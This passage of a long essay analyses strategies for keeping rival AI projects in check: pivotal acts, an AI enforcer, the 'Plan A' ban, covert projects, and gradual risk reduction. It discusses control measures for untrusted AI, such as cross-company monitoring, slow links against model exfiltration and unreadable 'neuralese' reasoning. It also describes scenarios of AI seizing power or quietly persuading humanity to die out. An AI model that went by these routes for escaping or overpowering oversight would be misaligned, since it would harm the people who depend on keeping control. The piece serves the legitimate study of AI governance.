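5. If the enforcer keeps improving, its owners must make every new version safe, including versions far more capable than the one that carried out the act.
6. So the enforcer either fails at some point or requires its owners to align ever stronger AI, which is the work that a task-limited AI was meant to spare them.

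Goertzel prefers an enforcer that hardly changes. When people asked how it would recognize a technology smarter than itself, he compared the enforcer to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This is a good answer as long as the people being supervised have little help from AI. Unlike chimps, people could spend decades improving a machine that might become smarter than the enforcer.

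An enforcer that improves brings a different risk, because any upgrade could produce an unsafe system. If each upgrade had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them went well would be 61% over the first 50 upgrades and 37% over the first 100. Competitive pressure could also return. Even a false rumor of an advanced covert project would give the owners a reason to install the next version before they had finished testing it.

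### What the enforcer's resources are worth

The fourth step assumes that the more capable AI wins, which may be wrong if the enforcer owns nearly everything. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that any new technology would let a powerless group defeat a dominant institution with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. A brilliant AI in a hidden data center would have no factories or army, and the enforcer could cut off its electricity.

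The side with more resources does not always win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny force and helped bring down the Aztec Empire within a few years. But he had many local allies, whereas an institution that relied only on loyal AI systems would offer an intruder few people to recruit. Finnveden and colleagues see computer security as their main uncertainty, because a single hack might cause trouble everywhere if one institution controls the world.

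They also concede that it could be hard to supervise an AI much more capable than the supervisors. The institution might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge, possibly by prohibiting any AI better than its own. Their solution therefore depends on keeping everyone's abilities fixed, which requires an effective prohibition.

Suppose the enforcer controls 99.9% of the world's computing power and never changes its methods. A covert project with the remaining 0.1% could match it by making its methods a thousand times as efficient. The table shows how long this would take at various rates of improvement, and how likely the project would be to stay hidden that long.

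| Yearly improvement in the project's methods | Time needed | Stays hidden if the yearly chance of discovery is 10% | Stays hidden if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 73% | 34% |
| 3-fold | 6 years | 52% | 11% |
| 1.6-fold | 15 years | 21% | 0.5% |
| 1.1-fold | 72 years | 0.05% | Practically zero |

The two faster rates come from an industry with plenty of chips and many researchers. A small group that could not publish or hire openly would probably be closer to the lower rows. It would also need more than equal computing power to defeat an enforcer with robots and weapons. But there might be many such groups. If a thousand of them each had an independent 0.05% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 39%.

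A head start therefore gives the enforcer years or decades, and good surveillance can then give it a high chance of stopping any one project. To keep rivals out for good, the enforcer also has to keep research extremely slow, find nearly every project early, or keep improving its own capabilities.

Upgrading AI systems may also be less dangerous than the objection suggests. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use very inefficient methods to align its systems, because it would have no unaligned competitors. It could spend decades studying one upgrade, or make each new system only slightly more capable than the last and have many copies of the old system check the new one's decisions. They also think AI at about human level would be enough to run the institution, although an AI able to carry out the decisive act might have to be much stronger.

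So the alignment problem returns, but there is far more time to work on it, provided no covert project is close to succeeding. A long-lived enforcer is therefore more plausible than the six steps imply, but its owners must be willing to use that time.

### Rivals inside the winning group

So far this section has treated those owners as a single actor, but a 2024 forum post, *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, describes how they might start racing against one another.

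In the post's scenario, a project makes people more intelligent, one generation after another. As a precaution, it uses each new version of its method on only a quarter of its members. The members build a limited AI that turns them into computer simulations with unlimited time to think, much like Yudkowsky's copied researchers. The scenario is deliberately generous in assuming that the limited AI permanently removes every outside threat, keeps everyone calm and sane, and ensures that the next AI will have exactly the goals its builders choose.

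By majority vote, the members can launch a sovereign AI, which would act on its own authority. They can also vote to exclude members whose minds the treatment has damaged. They already have a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goals, in which nobody has found a serious flaw, and they plan to study it for a long time. Then the following happens:

1. The newest generation realizes that the treatment has changed its values.
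2. The others could discover this at any moment and take away its votes.
3. If it waits, it will lose its say in how the sovereign AI interprets people's wishes and settles their disagreements.
4. If it launches now, it keeps its influence but risks an undiscovered flaw in the proposal.
5. It decides to take the risk and tells the others that waiting is dangerous, for instance because the next generation might secretly develop alien values.
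6. As the most capable group, and probably the most persuasive, it wins the vote.

The argument in the fifth step is true, since the speakers are themselves an example of the danger. The newest generation faces the same competitive pressure as a company in a race.

The other members might not catch the flaw, because people who are good at giving an AI their chosen goals may be poor at predicting what those goals would lead to. Similarly, people who can land someone on the moon may be poor at predicting how that will change society. The post cites Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Nobody noticed for years that one published version would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

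The comments on the post, described earlier, were about the word "pivotal" and did not address the mechanism. The discussion led the post's writer to change the title, which had implied that launching the limited AI was a good thing. It might not be, because removing outside rivals prevents one kind of disaster but makes it more likely that somebody will succeed in launching an AI with badly chosen goals.

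Each of the scenario's many specific details makes it less likely. A second version needs far fewer. In it, a large population controls the limited AI and can launch a sovereign AI with a two-thirds majority. Most people favor one set of goals, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support for the majority's goals started at 75% and fell by one percentage point a year, the majority would have about eight years to launch before its support dropped below two-thirds. Ordinary politics would be enough to create this deadline, even if nobody hid anything.

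A fixed waiting period would remove the deadline. If the limited AI refused to launch anything for 200 years, as in Goertzel's proposal, neither faction could gain by hurrying. But the founders would have to agree on the rule before they knew who would benefit from it, and make it impossible to repeal. They then could not shorten the wait, even for a good reason.

### The price of success

An enforcer that nobody can remove would also preserve its founders' mistakes. Bostrom writes that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run country today may fall behind its neighbors, lose people to emigration, or copy ideas that work elsewhere. A bad world government wouldn't face these pressures or have other countries to learn from. Trying to set up a singleton by force could also be dangerous, since other powers would resist.

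The features that would make the institution last would also remove checks on its rulers. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and loyal AI systems would not refuse. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions without any decisive act.

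Keeping many copies of a goal protects it from random damage, but if the goal was wrong at the start, every copy has the same error, and people might not notice. In another scenario from the discussion of internal time pressure, a global electorate chooses a sovereign AI whose method of combining people's wishes has a hidden flaw. Everyone lives happily for centuries, but the AI gradually persuades people that they need not go on, and humanity dies out within a few dozen generations. The designers had included a final judge who could veto the plan, but their method of simulating the judge produced someone too anxious to object.

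Errors could also spread beyond Earth. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers what would happen if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely, so how they were initially divided would shape everything that followed.

Goertzel asks what would happen if somebody saw a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and his whole answer is "Oops." He defends the proposal by saying that the alternatives may be worse. This defense is reasonable if an unaligned AI would otherwise kill everyone soon, but weak if a treaty could hold the danger off for a few decades.

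Finnveden and colleagues do not think all lasting institutions are bad, because some stability may be necessary to stop someone else from permanently imposing terrible values. They suggest that an institution could resist all changes except a few kinds that people have approved in advance, such as those made through democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, an AI enforcer could prevent dangerous projects and leave all other laws to voters.

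If voters can switch off an AI that enforces a ban on rivals, a future majority could end the ban by mistake or out of impatience, and rivals would return. But without that power, nobody could correct an enforcer that turned out to be harmful. Requiring a large majority over several successive elections would reduce both risks without removing either.

Finnveden and colleagues note that founders could give an institution only enough stability to last a few decades, then add more as people became surer of what they wanted. This would leave room to correct early mistakes, but the first version would offer only temporary protection, and its value would depend on what people learned while it lasted.

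## What the time gained would have to achieve

Many people who want to hold rivals back accept that nobody can do it forever. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Plan A think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. On this view, a delay is enough if it lasts until the world reaches an exit condition, a change after which enforcement could safely stop.

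Such a change has to come before enforcement breaks down. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that the deal would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If the risk continued at that rate, the deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years, 15% of lasting twenty and 2% to 3% of lasting forty. The later figures may be too low, since a deal that survived its first years might become sturdier, but enforcing the deal through a slow exit would clearly be far harder than through a quick one.

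Campaigners and researchers have published fairly vague conditions for ending a ban or halt. The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a global halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They think that this could take years, decades or centuries, and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* who works on gene editing worries that a pause might come when "no one has any game plan" for using the time.

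These conditions describe when a careful project could go ahead, not when enforcement could stop. Enforcement exists because of careless projects. Scientists might agree that one well-run laboratory could build a safe superintelligence while a hundred others could still build unsafe ones. Enforcement could stop only if those others had no reason to build unsafe AI, or if the world could withstand what they built.

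### Safe methods that cost nothing extra

If safe AI were as cheap, fast and capable as unsafe AI, competitive pressure would disappear. A few people might still build unsafe AI out of malice or carelessness, so others would need safe systems good enough to stop them.

A decisive act postpones the need for competitive safe AI, and removes it only if enforcement never ends. A large safety penalty is harmless only while someone keeps rivals out. Once enforcement lapses, builders can again choose any method, and a safe system with a tenfold penalty will lose to an unsafe one, as it would have before the act.

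Many leading models reason in written text, which helps people notice when something is wrong. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers models that instead reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Such models might achieve more with the same computing power but would be harder to align. During a ban, developers could keep to readable models and make up the difference with more chips. But the post argues that researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, since otherwise somebody must enforce a ban on them indefinitely.

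How long safe AI takes to catch up depends on how fast unsafe methods improve. Suppose that safe AI starts out a tenth as efficient as unsafe AI and that research doubles its efficiency every year. If unsafe methods don't improve, safe AI catches up in 3.3 years. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, catching up takes about ten years, and if they also double in efficiency every year, safe AI never catches up.

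Limits on research would therefore help, but they could also hinder efforts to make safe AI competitive, because some of that work is the kind that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts. Officials would have to permit improvements that help only safe designs and block those that also help unsafe ones, and many improvements would probably help both.

Nobody has good evidence on how long the work would take. Plan A's date of 2040 depends on a huge amount of research done by AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would have billions of AI systems at the level of top human experts work on alignment for a total of tens of billions of researcher-years.

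The planners would not trust these systems at first. They would keep the systems in data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and would use AI systems from other companies and countries to monitor them. In the best case, the research would replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove was safe.

Enforcement would continue in Plan A even after the planners became very certain that the AI systems were aligned. Governments would then give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no person could wreck the arrangement. This is closer to permanent enforcement by AI than to an end to enforcement. The campaign group PauseAI considers the possibility that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems. A ban could not then end with a handover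 to aligned AI.

Success would also be hard to recognize. Measuring the safety penalty would require comparing the best safe system with the best unsafe one, which the ban forbids building. Researchers could compare smaller versions, but the penalty might grow with scale.

Outsiders also see too little of what AI companies do. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes how the organization prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Companies could also remove information from the report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss what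 the companies had shared.

Under Plan A's open research, outsiders could repeat the experiments. That would make a scientific consensus much more meaningful, though the METR employee calls it "a very tall order". It would also show only what researchers know how to look for.

### Smarter researchers

Yudkowsky doubts that today's researchers would find a real solution however long they had. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that alignment researchers given a hundred years would choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. He and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore want humanity to invest in making some people more intelligent.

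Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement. Alchemists sincerely believed they were learning to make gold, and could not tell that belief from real knowledge. Scientists can usually correct such errors when they see the results, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own biases well enough to expect a design to work only when it really would. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity mainly by thinking, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

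They also think smarter people, whose brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's, would be easier to trust than AI. They concede that such a group might try to seize power, so they propose choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

Enforcement could safely stop only if smarter researchers produced cheap, safe methods or something else that removed the danger. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, suggests that they might also design better treaties and social norms, or speed up science and medicine so much that people saw less reason to rush toward superhuman AI.

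The main routes to greater human intelligence are selecting embryos or changing their genes, editing the genes of adults, and connecting brains to computers. Estimates of how well these would work are weak. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the options in a table its author labels "made-up numbers".

Editing adults' genes would be the quickest route if it worked. But someone who co-wrote a well-known proposal to do this commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post that the proposal had been far too optimistic and would need big breakthroughs. The same person thinks engineering embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Those children would then have to grow up, and a critic of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that someone born with enhanced intelligence today would not be an active researcher for at least 20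 to 25 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades for the alignment work itself. If the enhancement technology took 10 to 20 years to develop, the enhanced people another 20 to 25 to grow up, and their research 10 to 30, enforcement of a halt on AI development would have to last about 40 to 75 years. They recognize that the plan cannot win a race, so they want AI development to stop first. They call the plan's prospects very uncertain and recommend it as one option among several.

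*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues briefly that greater intelligence would reduce the risk. Making people less intelligent would presumably not make them safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best possible one, so raising it should help. This is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes intelligence has one overall effect. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are very intelligent, and that enhanced people might race faster. An effective ban would limit that danger while it lasted.

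One commenter had in mind raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points. Kokotajlo thinks this would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and considers it very unlikely even after 60. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a group of more intelligent researchers, which is much more feasible, but everyone else would then have to judge a solution they might not understand. A group that had repeatedly been right about other hard problems would deserve more trust, but that evidence would be indirect, because no other problem would test whether its members could align a superintelligence.

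### A society that can withstand dangerous AI

Enforcement could also stop if the spread of dangerous AI abilities no longer caused catastrophic damage. Kokotajlo mentions several changes that might make the world readier for superintelligence in a few decades, including better public reasoning, widely available lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and rules that make developers prove their systems are safe. Barnett and Scher say that a long halt would give society time to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons.

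However, they are pessimistic about relying on defense, especially against biological weapons. They ask whether many aligned AI systems devoted to defense could contain hostile ones, but leave the question open. If defensive systems were necessary, they would have to be about as capable as the attackers' AI or have far more resources. A prepared society might therefore need competitive safe AI too, although better vaccines, secure software and protected infrastructure would reduce how much that AI had to do.

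How much time would be needed is largely guesswork. A commenter on Plan A hoped that in a hundred years the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development then. That hope is about politics in general, and Europe went through a world war in the hundred years since 1926.

Governments could test some preparations directly, for instance by having trusted teams attack their computer networks or rehearsing the response to an epidemic. Passing such tests would show that society could cope with known threats, but it would be little evidence that society could cope with a superintelligence, which could find kinds of attack the testers had not imagined. Preparation is therefore a more convincing way out when the danger is AI that helps people do harm than when it is AI that could overpower humanity by itself.

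### What piles up during a pause

A long pause might make its own ending more dangerous. If chips and methods accumulate while a ban forbids using them to build stronger AI, the ban's collapse could bring years of progress at once.

Forethought's post puts numbers on this "dry tinder" problem in Plan A:

1. The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.
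2. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster.
3. If the deal failed in 2033, such a burst would be 25 times faster than without the deal (5²), and in 2040 about 600 times faster (5⁴).
4. A burst that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks, or less than a day.

Methods would accumulate too, because companies could research and publish techniques that regulators did not let them use. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start such a burst.

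How bad this is depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a race today would almost certainly kill everyone, making a later race faster would make things only slightly worse. But if the risk today were only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the pause could create a danger that did not exist before. Fear of a sudden jump could also lead people to keep extending a ban even after safety had improved.

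Proponents differ on how to handle the chips and research that could build up in the time gained. The draft treaty would allow much less buildup, because it restricts research as well as training and could cap chip production. The AI Futures Project accepts the buildup to get large models with readable reasoning, and relies on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Dismantling the chip industry would largely remove the stockpile of chips.

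Forethought's post argues that governments might not carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the rival from rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. The post tentatively favors freezing the supply of chips and letting methods advance slowly, because governments could easily add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy valuable ones. This would leave less room for an intelligence explosion if the deal failed, but covert projects can copy methods more easily than chips, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. The post leaves open which approach is safer but accepts the basic logic of Plan A.

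### Whether safety research would stall

Another objection is that people cannot learn to align powerful AI without any to study. One of Plan A's authors argues that if a deal is going to fail after three years, it is better to spend those years improving AI under supervision than to freeze it immediately, because researchers would learn more from stronger systems, which can do more safety research and are more like the ones people fear.

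Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its proposals. Christiano disagrees on both points. He expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and notes that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with one. Checking may be harder in alignment research, because a flaw could stay hidden until the system was powerful, but researchers could at least use AI for the parts of the work they can test.

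Some research would continue under a freeze, using existing models and small training runs. A supporter of stricter limits commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post that theoretical work like MIRI's needs hardly any computing power and probably won't need much for decades. But being able to continue this work doesn't mean it would succeed.

Barnett and Scher suggest a compromise in which most development stops while one closely guarded international project develops advanced AI slowly. The project would give researchers strong systems to study, but its models would need protection from theft, and its staff would have to resist pressure to hurry.

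### Lowering the risk bit by bit

Christiano thinks the search for one decisive act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in ordinary ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" (easy opportunities to gain money or power) that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already repaired weak software and taken the most profitable work, an unaligned AI that arrives later has fewer of these opportunities.

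Each step in this approach makes safe AI cheaper, regulation more likely or society harder to overpower, and no single step has to save the world. The approach therefore works toward the same ways out of competitive pressure as a pause, but without first stopping every rival.

Christiano also thinks a decisive act would provoke the fiercest opposition. A company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He believes Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments to adopt the same restrictions would be a historically unusual success, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is.

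He agrees that AI systems could seize power abruptly, that AI may go from weak to very strong in little time, and that governments may handle the problem badly. But he expects AI to improve gradually enough that aligned systems do a lot of useful work before anyone can build an AI that overpowers the world.

One reader replied that gradual improvements still have to lead to a stable state in which no system, or group of systems, can pull away from the rest of the world by growing slightly faster. The reader thought that every proposal able to stop a system or group from pulling away looked much like a pivotal act.

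Someone else answered that it is hard to grow faster than the rest of the world for long, because growth depends on trade, which enriches trading partners too. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year for ten years, but only because it started with a tiny share of the car market. This argument is good for companies but weaker for an AI that could design and run its own factories, or steal what it needed.

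Another reply was that modest measures may be enough. People might delay dangerous AI by a year or more for every year they work at it, possibly with AI's help, and if they kept that up, the danger would never arrive. But many laboratories and governments would have to enforce this ending, and it would fail if they stopped too soon.

Aligned systems may also be unable to eliminate all the free energy. They can use up some opportunities by doing profitable work and repairing software, but they presumably would not blackmail officials or release a virus. They would have to block those opportunities instead, which may be impossible where attack is much easier than defense. One participant in the discussion thought the choice between a pivotal act and gradual risk reduction might depend mainly on this problem.

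*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle position and prefers the term "AI defense system". It leaves open the form of the defense but insists that aligned AI must be capable enough to provide it. Many groups could build such a system in small steps, without anyone destroying a rival's chips, but they would have to finish enough of it before the first unsafe AI could break through.
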